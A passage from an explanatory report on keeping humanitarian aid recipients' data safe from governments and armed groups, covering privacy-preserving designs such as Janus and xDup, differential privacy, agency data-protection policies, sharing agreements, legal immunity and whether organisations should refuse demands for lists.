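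Neither version can detect whether a recipient is being coerced. A militia can wait outside and take the rice or the card. Storing a fingerprint on the card would stop a thief from using it, but a commander could still force the owner to collect the rice.

*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (2024), another collaboration with the ICRC, extends the idea from fixed rations to a budget that families can spend on what they need most. This is more useful to families, but the system has to hide more, since a series of purchases reveals more about a family than collecting a monthly bag of rice.

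### Catching double registration without a fingerprint database

The card system works only if nobody can register twice. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to check this with biometrics that reveals to the registration station only whether a person is already registered.

Janus splits the work between the registration station and a second computer, the biometric provider, which the same organisation runs somewhere safer. In the simplest version, the station splits each template into two shares. If part of a template is 1011, the station picks random digits, say 0110, and keeps them as its share. It sends the provider 1101, which has a 1 wherever the template and the random digits differ. Each share alone is random, and 1011 can be recovered only by combining the two.

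When a new person arrives, the two computers run a cryptographic procedure that compares the new scan with every stored template without either computer seeing the stored templates. The station then deletes the scan. The computers can also refresh their halves of the stored data regularly, so a thief who stole one half in January and the other in June could not combine them.

EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions and timed a single check on one processor core:

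| Version | Where the templates are | People registered | Four fingerprints | Two irises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split halves | Half on each computer | 1,000 | 52 seconds, 2.36 GiB of traffic | 39 seconds, 0.93 GiB |
| Computing on encrypted data | Encrypted at the station, with the key at the provider | About 8,000 | 4.4 seconds, 155 MiB | 40 seconds, 56 MiB |
| Secure hardware | In a sealed part of the station's processor | About 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB |

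The split-halves version would be impractical in a camp with a weak connection because it transfers so much data. The hardware version is by far the fastest, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the kind of processor it relies on. EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend split halves for small projects and computing on encrypted data for larger ones. A typical ICRC programme supports between 1,000 and 10,000 people.

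Accuracy is a harder problem than speed. Janus searches a whole database, so the risk of a false match grows with each person enrolled. If one comparison in 10,000 gives a false match, a newcomer to a programme of 10,000 people has a 63 percent chance of being wrongly refused a ration. Requiring four fingers to match at once solves this. With a false match rate of 1 percent per finger, the chance of all four matching the same stranger is one in 100 million, so only about one newcomer in 10,000 would be turned away by mistake. But the stricter test misses more people who register twice. If the scanner fails to recognise each finger 2 percent of the time, up to 8 percent of them will escape detection. The calculation also assumes that errors on different fingers are independent, which is doubtful when hands are worn or dirty.

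These error rates were calculated, not measured. EdalatNejad and colleagues used random data in place of fingerprints, which was enough to test the speed and meant they didn't have to collect anyone's biometrics. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) used face data from a humanitarian project in Ethiopia to test a different way of protecting templates, and calls the results promising.

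Janus deals with seizure better than any other design here. When the Taliban captured American scanners in 2021, nobody could switch them off from abroad. If soldiers captured a Janus station, the organisation could tell the provider to stop answering its queries, and the station could no longer search its data. Until then, the soldiers could still scan prisoners one by one and learn which were registered.

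Protection against a lawful demand depends on who runs the system. Both computers belong to one organisation, so a court with power over that organisation could order it to combine the two halves. The ICRC is immune from such orders in many countries, but most NGOs are not.

The published work on the card and on Janus has not gone beyond prototypes. SPRING Lab, the EPFL group behind both designs, warns in the code repository for *Janus* that the code is not suitable for production. Koltermann (2024), in *JANUS*, presented the system for CISPA as a tool that its researchers had developed with the ICRC. Wouter Lueks, who worked on both designs, could imagine a prototype combining them, according to the German science news service idw. Moving from a prototype to use in a camp is a large step, because someone has to maintain the software, answer for its mistakes and train the clerks.

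### Comparing two agencies' lists

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the people who appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. In one common form, each agency scrambles its entries with its own secret number. If h is the number that stands for a person, and the agencies' secrets are a and b, the method relies on (hᵃ)ᵇ being equal to (hᵇ)ᵃ.

For example, suppose both agencies have a person whose number is 4, and they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Agency A, whose secret is 3, calculates 4³ and sends the remainder, 18. Agency B, whose secret is 5, raises 18 to the fifth power and gets 3. B also calculates 4⁵ and sends the remainder, 12, which A raises to the third power, also getting 3. The results match, so both agencies have registered the person. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secrets.

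Agency B can't repeat the hashing attack on its own computer, because it doesn't know A's secret. But it could add every possible identity number to its own list and see which ones match A's. Agencies therefore need to limit the size of the lists and the number of comparisons.

This form of the method also requires exact matches, which lost papers and misspelt names often make impossible. Rausch and colleagues designed xDup for these cases. It breaks each record into short pieces. "Fatima" becomes fa, at, ti, im, ma, and "Fatema" becomes fa, at, te, em, ma, so the two names share three pieces. It then turns the pieces into a string of 511 ones and zeros, so that similar records give similar strings. The strings of two unrelated records should differ in about half their positions, and xDup reports a possible duplicate when two strings differ in 132 or fewer.

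Each field team splits its strings into two random-looking halves, as in Janus, and sends one half to each of two organisations' headquarters. The two headquarters' computers jointly compare new arrivals with everyone already registered, and return the answer in two halves that only the field team can combine. A state would have to compel or hack both headquarters to read the strings.

For ethical reasons, Rausch and colleagues tested xDup on invented records instead of real aid data. With 131,072 people already registered, it missed about 0.6 percent of duplicates and wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of new people, or about two false alarms in a batch of 2,048 arrivals. They estimated that checking a batch of that size would take three hours and 456 GiB of traffic between the headquarters. Checking one person took 7 to 11 seconds in their measurements.

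The matches still expose people. The field team learns which other organisation has registered the person, which could be sensitive if it were an HIV charity. A committee with a representative of each team then compares the full records to decide whether the match is real. If 15 percent of the 2,048 arrivals were duplicates, the organisations would open about 300 people's files to one another, far fewer than the whole list.

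A field team under duress could also submit the names of wanted people to see which ones are registered. Rausch and colleagues note that every deduplication system has this weakness, and that capping the number of queries can only limit the damage. They also warn of "privacy-washing", using strong cryptography to justify a check that should not be made. An immigration office could use private set intersection just as well to compare its list with a shelter's.

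By their account, aid organisations that compared lists were still sharing records directly or exchanging hashes in 2026.

### Adding noise to published totals

Organisations also publish totals, and even these can reveal information about individuals. For example, a clinic might report 12 patients on HIV treatment in a village one week and 13 the next. If only one woman moved to the village in between, her neighbours can guess that she is the new patient.

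Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to the figure. The rule is that any published result must be almost as likely whether or not a particular person is in the data. Formally, for two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where M is the procedure that adds the noise and ε (epsilon) sets how much the two probabilities may differ. A smaller ε gives more privacy and a less accurate figure.

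With ε = 0.5, the clinic would add noise that changes the count by 2 patients on average, and by more than 6 about one time in twenty. It might publish 14 in the first week and 11 in the second. Any published figure is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely if the woman is a patient as if she isn't. A neighbour who thought there was a 50 percent chance that she was a patient could be no more than 62 percent sure after seeing one figure.

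The noise makes no practical difference to a total of 40,000, but it can ruin a total of 12. The noise also protects patients less with each report, because an observer can average it away. To keep the same protection over 52 weekly reports, the clinic would have to add noise averaging 104 patients to each one, which would make the figures useless, so the clinic would do better to report once or twice a year.

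Differential privacy hides individuals but not groups. In the earlier example of a valley with 340 women and only 35 men under 50, an army could still see that most of the men were missing if noise changed each count by two or three people. Noise also doesn't protect the register behind the totals, which a state can still demand or seize.

### What remains exposed

The designs leave different things for each kind of attacker:

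| Design | Lawful demand | Seizure | Hack | Curious partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed list | Hashes that a state can match to its own registry | The same | The same | The same |
| Biometric on a card | No central biometric file | Cards, one at a time | No central biometric file | Whatever the card reader sees |
| Aid card | The registration list, but no record of who collected | The registration list, or used tags | The same | Ration sizes and tags |
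| Janus | Both halves, if the court has power over the organisation | Yes-or-no answers until the provider stops | One meaningless half | Nothing at the provider |
| xDup | Both halves, if two headquarters comply | Answers to queries, until someone cuts off the team | One meaningless half | Possible duplicates and who registered them |
| Noisy totals | The register behind them | The same | The same | Approximate totals |

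None of these measures hides a person who has to collect aid in public. Anyone can photograph people at the gate, and a state with face recognition can identify them without the organisation's list. Smaller, more frequent distributions or home deliveries might expose recipients less, but they cost more and require more staff to travel.

The designs also suit some kinds of aid better than others. A card can show that someone is entitled to rice without naming them, but the ICRC can't look for a missing son without knowing who he is, and a nurse treating tuberculosis needs the patient's history. Anonymous cards for recipients would also not have changed Israel's demand for staff lists.

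Cash aid sent through payment or phone companies brings back many of the records that the card removes, because those companies keep their own. The ICRC notes that many payment firms see biometrics as a simple way to meet their duty to check customers' identities. An organisation can hand out banknotes instead, but then it has to move them through a war zone.

Donors also push for more data. The ICRC describes growing demands for "end-to-end auditability", although donors do not explicitly require biometrics. A sealed total can show an auditor whether ten bags left the warehouse for ten legitimate claims, but it doesn't let the auditor phone recipients to ask whether the rice arrived, or let a government check their names against a sanctions list. Donors would have to accept weaker checks on individuals to keep recipients safer.

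A host authority may forbid a system it can't read. In Yemen in 2019, the Houthis objected to WFP's biometric register because they would be unable to supervise it, and stronger encryption would have given them more reason to object. An organisation using a system that officials can't read can truthfully tell them it has no list of who collected food. This protects a local employee only if the officials believe it, and they can still withhold the organisation's permit until it agrees to keep a list.

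## Do policies, laws and agreements keep shared data from being misused?

If a ministry will only license organisations that keep a list the ministry can read, those organisations have to rely on rules to control how the list is used. Aid organisations wrote most of these rules for themselves. The rules can stop an aid worker from emailing the list to the wrong person, but they do far less to restrict an official who already has it.

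### What staff should do when an authority asks

In *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* (third edition, 2024), Marelli, the head of the ICRC's data protection office, tells organisations with legal immunity to "refuse to accede to" requests for personal data unless disclosure is necessary in the best interest of both the people in the records and humanitarian action. He warns that giving personal data to a party to a conflict can harm those people and cause the organisation to lose access.

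An organisation without immunity may have to obey a valid order to disclose data. Marelli suggests that it first consider whether the country has independent courts, whether the authority is fighting in the conflict, and what the data could reveal indirectly. For example, a record of someone's food needs can reveal their religion. If a law could force a disclosure that exposes people to persecution, the organisation should consider not collecting the data.

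UNHCR has two policies in force. The older, UNHCR's *Data Protection Policy* of 2015, covers refugees and others it helps. It lets staff give a person's data to national police or courts only if:

- the data are necessary for dealing with a serious crime, and the police or court has authority over that crime;
- the data would substantially help, and the authority can't get them elsewhere;
- the transfer would not interfere disproportionately with anyone's rights;
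- victims and witnesses have consented to the transfer of their own data.

These conditions would rule out giving the police a whole register. But requests for registers usually come from a refugee ministry that wants to plan services, print identity cards or organise returns, and the conditions for those requests are looser. The ministry must have a legitimate purpose and protect the data about as well as UNHCR does. Staff must tell refugees about the transfer and check that it won't damage their trust or the perception of UNHCR as independent and non-political. They should also seek a written transfer agreement, "unless there are satisfactory reasons not to do so".

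The newer policy, UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022), sets the overall framework, and UNHCR must review it by the end of 2027. It allows UNHCR to reuse data for compatible purposes, including the "seeking of solutions" for refugees, which UNHCR considers to include voluntary return. A transfer like the one in Bangladesh, where registration data reached Myanmar, might therefore count as a compatible use today.

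The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates UN agencies and other large aid organisations, published the second edition of its guidance for the whole sector, *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action*, in 2023. The guidance's principles are not a compliance standard, and an organisation's own policies and legal obligations take precedence over them. It also excludes personnel data, so it did not help the organisations that had to decide whether to give Israel their staff lists.

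One of the IASC's worked examples resembles the situation in Yemen. An armed faction controls the north of a country, holds up aid convoys and demands lists of recipients every month. The agencies' information managers decide, after an impact assessment, to share the personal data so that they can keep their access and avoid endangering staff. They notify the people on the lists and adopt "operational, technical and legal safeguards" against misuse by the faction. The example leaves out what legal safeguard would bind an armed group and what happens to someone on the list who objects. An organisation that started from Marelli's advice would probably have refused to share the data.

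In 2020, Switzerland, the ICRC and OCHA began a dialogue that produced six guidelines for donors and the organisations they fund. Both sides should keep the affected people at the centre, state why they want the data, agree requirements at the outset, assess risks together, train their staff and support research (Cassard, Campo and Belina, 2023). Cassard and colleagues, who come from the three institutions, stress that the framework is not a legal document. A donor that ignores it breaks no contract unless the two sides have written its terms into one. Cassard and colleagues also note that few donor contracts had explicit clauses on data sharing. Two years later, Fast, Campo and Cerutti still saw a need for more specific guidance.

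The ICRC says its AI policy, adopted in 2024, requires humans to stay in control of decisions that affect people's lives, rights and dignity. The policy covers the ICRC's own use of AI, so it would count against letting software decide who gets food, but it can't stop an army from running a captured list through a targeting system. In *Trying to square the circle*, Devidal (2024) describes a sector chasing "AI for Good" while struggling to find effective safeguards.

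### Who can punish a breach

| Rules | Who can enforce them | Against whom | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC data protection rules | The ICRC's own data protection office and commission | The ICRC | Internal review |
| UNHCR policies | UNHCR's managers and the High Commissioner | UNHCR | Correction, deletion, a halt to processing or an apology |
| IASC guidance | Nobody, though coordination bodies monitor its use | Nobody | An entry in a log of incidents |
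| Donor framework | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing, unless a contract repeats the terms |
| GDPR | European regulators and courts | Organisations covered by EU law | Orders, fines and compensation |

None of these rules gives anyone power over a host government.

UNHCR's complaints procedure shows how little refugees can expect from its internal rules. A refugee complains first to the official responsible for the data, usually the head of the country office, who may have approved sharing it. If the refugee is not satisfied with the answer, a committee with at least one outside member reviews the case and makes a recommendation, and the High Commissioner decides. UNHCR limits the remedies to information, a copy of the data, correction, deletion, a halt to processing or a written apology. It never has to pay compensation or make a public statement.

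The GDPR is much stronger because regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm. If a Danish charity mishandles a Somali's data, that person has, in principle, the same rights as a Dane, though a refugee in a camp is unlikely to know that the Danish regulator exists.

### A sharing agreement, clause by clause

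Suppose an aid agency agrees to help a ministry print identity cards for 12,000 refugees. A careful agreement might contain these terms:

| Clause | Possible wording | What the ministry can do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Name, photograph, date of birth and registration number only | Nothing, since it never receives the rest, though it may hold some of it already |
| Purpose | Printing cards, with no police, border or military use | Use the file for other purposes without telling the agency |
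| Onward transfer | No other ministry or government may have the data without written permission | Copy the file, which leaves no trace the agency can see |
| Retention | Delete everything 30 days after printing and certify it | Sign the certificate and keep a copy |
| Audit | An independent auditor may inspect the system twice a year | Refuse the auditor a visa, or show a different system |
| Exit | The agency may stop at once after a breach, and the ministry must delete what it has | Keep everything it has already received |

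The agency can enforce the fields clause and the first half of the exit clause by itself, because it only has to withhold data. The other clauses depend on the ministry's good faith. Foreign courts will generally not hear a claim against a government over how it polices its own territory, and many agreements with ministries leave disputes to negotiation. If the ministry breaches the agreement, the agency can publicise the breach, complain to donors or stop its aid, but stopping aid hurts refugees more than officials.

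Under UNHCR's policy, a transfer agreement must specify the purpose, the data fields and the security measures, and provide for supervision and review. UNHCR must also get a written promise of confidentiality. The listed terms do not include a deletion date or an explicit ban on passing the data on, although staff could add both.

The rules for partner NGOs are tighter. Under UNHCR's *Data Protection Agreement*, a partner needs prior authorisation before anyone else can process the data on its behalf. UNHCR can enforce this because the partner depends on it for money and would find it hard to get another contract. When a ministry controls the agency's visas, UNHCR is the one that depends on the other party.

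An agency can get some leverage by sharing gradually. If it sends the 12,000 records in monthly batches of 1,000 and learns of misuse after the fourth, it can still withhold 8,000. But regular transfers can also keep the ministry's file up to date, and aid data is useful for finding people because it is current. The one-time transfer in Lebanon avoided that, but left UNHCR with nothing to withhold.

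The agency could more safely keep the register itself and answer the ministry's queries. The ministry would submit a registration number and learn only whether it was valid. The agency would log every query, so it would notice if someone checked 5,000 numbers in one night. It could then enforce the audit clause without visiting the ministry. But this works only for checks, not for tasks that need the data themselves, such as printing cards.

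Courts in the recipient's own country can give orders to the officials holding the records, which an agreement can't do. A Kenyan judge ordered the government to remove its own citizens from the refugee database, and an American judge suspended the sharing of Medicaid data with ICE, although neither order worked smoothly. A firewall in national law would protect people better than the same promise in an agreement, provided the courts are independent and willing to rule against the government on security. Israel's High Court, for example, sided with the state over staff lists.

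### Adding terms about AI

An ordinary purpose clause already forbids using a food register to train a targeting model, since that isn't distributing food. Naming AI still helps, because a ministry could argue that training a model is merely analysis. A useful clause would ban anyone from using the records to:

- train, fine-tune or test a model;
- score people for security or immigration purposes;
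- link the records to police, phone or military files;
- choose targets for arrest or attack.

The clause should also cover models trained in breach of it, because deleting the file doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos as well as the photos themselves. An aid agency could ask for the same remedy in its contracts with technology companies and, if necessary, sue to enforce it.

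The clause is much weaker against an army. Armies keep secret the sources they use to choose targets, so nobody on the list could show that their address had come from the agency.

Suppliers can sometimes enforce their terms of use against a state. Microsoft withdrew some services from the Israeli army over reports that it was storing Palestinians' calls, citing a ban on using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The army depended on those services, and few aid agencies have similar leverage over a government. But the ban had not prevented the practice, and Microsoft acted only after journalists exposed it.

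### European law as a reason to refuse

European law can help an NGO refuse a government's demand for data, even though the law doesn't bind that government. An NGO that could be fined at home can tell a ministry that it isn't allowed to comply, which sounds less accusatory than saying it doesn't trust the ministry. This argument works best on officials who want to keep European aid. Israel's High Court, however, dismissed the conflict between European and Israeli law as imaginary.

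An NGO also needs a lawful way to send data to countries whose privacy protection the EU has not approved, which is most countries. Marelli notes that this approval, called an adequacy decision, will rarely be available. Many organisations use standard contractual clauses, issued by the European Commission in 2021, in which the recipient promises to protect the data, tell the sender if a government demands it, and challenge the demand if it seems unlawful. These promises make sense for a cloud company or another NGO, but a security ministry that signed the clauses would have to report its own demands and challenge any that seemed unlawful.

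A signed contract isn't always enough to protect shared data. Marelli gives the example of an organisation that wants to send files on vulnerable people to an NGO. The NGO has accepted the standard clauses, but it has lost data before and an armed group may attack its office. Marelli advises the organisation to seriously consider not sending the files.

Some NGOs give their staff stricter instructions than the law does. The charity Humanity & Inclusion's *General Personal Data Protection Policy* applies alongside the law, and whichever is more protective takes precedence. This helps in countries with weak privacy law. But if a local law orders staff to hand over patient files, following the policy could mean breaking the law. A nurse who refuses could be taken to the local police station, and the charity's lawyers may be far away in Lyon.

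### How far immunity protects the records

The UN's immunity gives its agencies legal grounds to refuse demands for data, which most NGOs lack. If a member state violates that immunity, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The 1946 convention requires both sides to accept the opinion as decisive, but the Court cannot enforce it. In October 2025 it advised that Israel must respect the immunities of UN bodies in the occupied Palestinian territory, and Israel rejected the opinion. The procedure is even less useful against an armed group such as the Houthis, which is not a member state and seized UN servers despite the convention.

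Data can also lose their immunity when an agency sends them to a local NGO. Marelli lists this among the reasons not to share data even with a valid contract. The UN could require partners to work directly in its own systems and keep no copies, but this would need reliable internet connections, and soldiers could still force someone to log in.

Immunity also protects agencies from legal claims by the people whose data they hold. A refugee generally can't sue UNHCR in a national court, and UNHCR states that its complaints procedure doesn't affect its immunity. Similarly, the ICRC says its own data protection office and commission enforce its rules. Without immunity, states could use lawsuits to open these organisations' files. But an agency such as UNHCR could keep its immunity and still accept an outside reviewer who can award compensation, without letting any government see its records.

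### A digital red cross

A red cross painted on a hospital roof shows pilots that they must not attack the building, but servers have no recognised equivalent. In 2020 the ICRC began studying a digital emblem that would mark the computer systems of medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and it worked with several research institutions on possible designs.

In one design, the Authentic Digital Emblem, the protected organisation publishes a statement that a certain server is protected and signs it with a cryptographic key. States or other recognised authorities vouch for the key, so a criminal can't simply declare a server protected. A military hacker's software can check the signature before an attack. The check looks like ordinary internet traffic, so it doesn't reveal the planned operation, and attackers have less reason to skip it.

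In October 2024, states and Red Cross organisations at their international conference encouraged the ICRC to continue its work on the emblem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards, took up the subject the following year. States would still have to agree on a legal basis for the emblem, for example by amending the rules attached to the Geneva Conventions.

The emblem would mainly prevent mistakes, such as malicious software spreading from an army's network to a hospital's, and would do much less against someone who wants the data. The laws of war protect medical services from attack, but it is less settled whether secretly copying their records violates that protection. The attackers who broke into the ICRC's servers in 2021 had written code for those particular machines, so they knew the servers belonged to the ICRC. The emblem could even make servers easier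 for such attackers to find. It would also not cover most of the data discussed here, because WFP's register and an ordinary NGO's food lists are not part of medical or Red Cross systems.

### What WFP's auditors found

WFP's audits are some of the best evidence of whether organisations follow their own rules. In 2016 WFP adopted a guide to personal data protection that covered data minimisation and security. The following year its auditors found that staff had collected unnecessary details about beneficiaries, such as their religion, and had copied and sent files without adequate protection.

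The 2021 audit of SCOPE found that most of the identities in the system were inactive, which shows how hard it is to delete data on time. Some of those people might have needed help again, and keeping their records would have saved them from having to re-register.

WFP's auditors were still finding serious gaps when they audited its technology suppliers in 2024 and its Palantir platform in 2025, nine years after it adopted the guide. The audits covered different systems, so they don't show whether WFP has improved overall.

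WFP may look worse than other agencies partly because it publishes so many of its audits. An agency that publishes none could have the same faults. Internal auditors can set deadlines for fixing problems, but they can't fine anyone and have no right to inspect a ministry that received WFP's data. They can therefore establish that staff sent a file without permission, but not what the recipient did with it.

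There is less evidence on the sector-wide rules. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Policy* page reports that humanitarians in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the actions in the IASC guidance. Most often this is a protocol that sets out how sensitive different types of data are and how agencies should share them, which helps a new employee who doesn't know whether clinic locations are secret. But the figure doesn't show whether staff follow the measures their country has adopted.

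### Assessing the risk before collecting

An impact assessment is a written study of who a plan to handle personal data could harm, and how to prevent that harm. It is most useful before anyone has registered, when the organisation can still decide not to ask where people come from. Once the records exist, a ministry can demand them and an army can capture them, whatever the assessment recommends. Under the IASC guidance, organisations should redesign or stop an activity if its foreseeable risks outweigh its benefits.

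At UNHCR, the official responsible for assessing the risk of sharing data is usually the head of the country office, who also has to stay on good terms with the government that wants the data. Specialists at headquarters can advise against a transfer, but the country head has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable. UNHCR did not carry out a full assessment in Bangladesh, where more than 800,000 names were at stake. An outside reviewer with the power to delay a transfer would help more than a longer assessment form. Publishing a summary of each assessment would also let refugees and rights groups point out dangers the office had missed, though the summary would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

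The assessment should also cover what happens if the government falls or an army approaches. UNHCR tells staff to move case files if security collapses, or destroy them as a last resort. Otherwise, it keeps individual case files permanently. Both rules make sense because a file may be a refugee's only proof of persecution. But an office with 20 years of files may have only a few hours to move or delete them, so it needs to practise.

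### Refuse, or share a little and stay?

Some humanitarians think an organisation should refuse demands for personal data from a party to a conflict, even if it has to leave. Others would share a few data fields with the government to keep clinics open. MSF considered a version of the second approach in Gaza, while Oxfam ruled it out.

The best argument for refusing to share data is that an organisation can regain lost access but can't take back data it has handed over. An expelled organisation may return in a year, as three did to Sudan, but a government can keep a list indefinitely and use it under a new leader with different aims. Refusing also protects other organisations. If officials learn that they can get a list by threatening to withhold visas, they will threaten the next charity too, and governments elsewhere may copy them. A reputation for never sharing is valuable only if the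 organisation keeps to it even when refusing has serious consequences.

The best argument for sharing a little data is that leaving will certainly harm people, while the harm from sharing may never happen. Patients who lose their dialysis, for example, will die. The state may already know almost everything on the list, and an organisation that stays can see abuses and negotiate over the next demand. Someone who opposes sharing also has to explain why people in need should suffer for a principle they had no part in choosing.

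A calculation with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an organisation's clinics serve 50,000 people, and refusing to share data would close them, leading to 60 extra deaths a year. If the organisation gives the government a list, there is a 2 percent chance that officials will use it to find and kill 500 people, an expected loss of 10 lives. Sharing looks clearly better, and would remain better until the chance reached 12 percent.

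If other clinics could take over two-thirds of the work, closing would lead to 20 deaths instead of 60. If fear of the list kept 15 percent of patients away, 9 of the original 60 deaths would happen even with the clinics open. If both were true, sharing would lead to about 19 deaths and leaving to about 20, so a small change in any estimate could reverse the decision. Organisations rarely know any of these numbers. The people killed through the list would also have been harmed by an organisation they trusted, which many people would consider worse than a failure to help.

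An organisation can reasonably give a health ministry names and dates of birth to continue a vaccination programme in a peaceful country. No contract can make it safe to give an army the addresses of people who fled from it. For requests between these extremes, the evidence supports limited sharing only if the shared fields would do little harm even in the hands of the most dangerous recipient the organisation can foresee, whatever the original recipient promises.

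Refusing to share data doesn't always mean leaving at once. Several organisations that refused to give Israel their lists kept working in Gaza through local staff, although they couldn't bring in supplies. Staying can be better for patients than withdrawing, but local employees face most of the danger and should have a real say in the decision.

### Refusing together

A government can easily expel one charity and let another take over its work, but replacing all of them at once is much harder. Organisations are therefore more likely to succeed if they jointly refuse to share data, but each has a reason to comply because it can gain the funding and access of those that refuse. In Gaza, enough organisations supplied staff data for Israel to keep some aid running without those that refused.

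Aid organisations in Afghanistan won limited concessions through joint pressure, in a dispute that wasn't about data. When the Taliban banned women from working for NGOs in December 2022, CARE, the Norwegian Refugee Council, Save the Children and others suspended their programmes. Within weeks the Taliban had allowed women to continue in some health work, and several organisations partly resumed. The Taliban did not lift the ban, and people went without aid in the meantime.

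Organisations would have a better chance of resisting a government's demands for data if they agreed on limits beforehand. The information-sharing protocol that agencies often adopt at the start of an emergency could name the fields that no member will give to a party to the conflict, such as home addresses, ethnicity and the names of relatives. UN agencies and the ICRC could refuse first, because their immunity gives them the strongest legal grounds. Small local NGOs have the most to lose, and some would need money to survive a suspension. Donors could promise to keep paying the staff of any organisation that lost its permit because it kept to the agreement, although they would first have to stop asking for the same data themselves.
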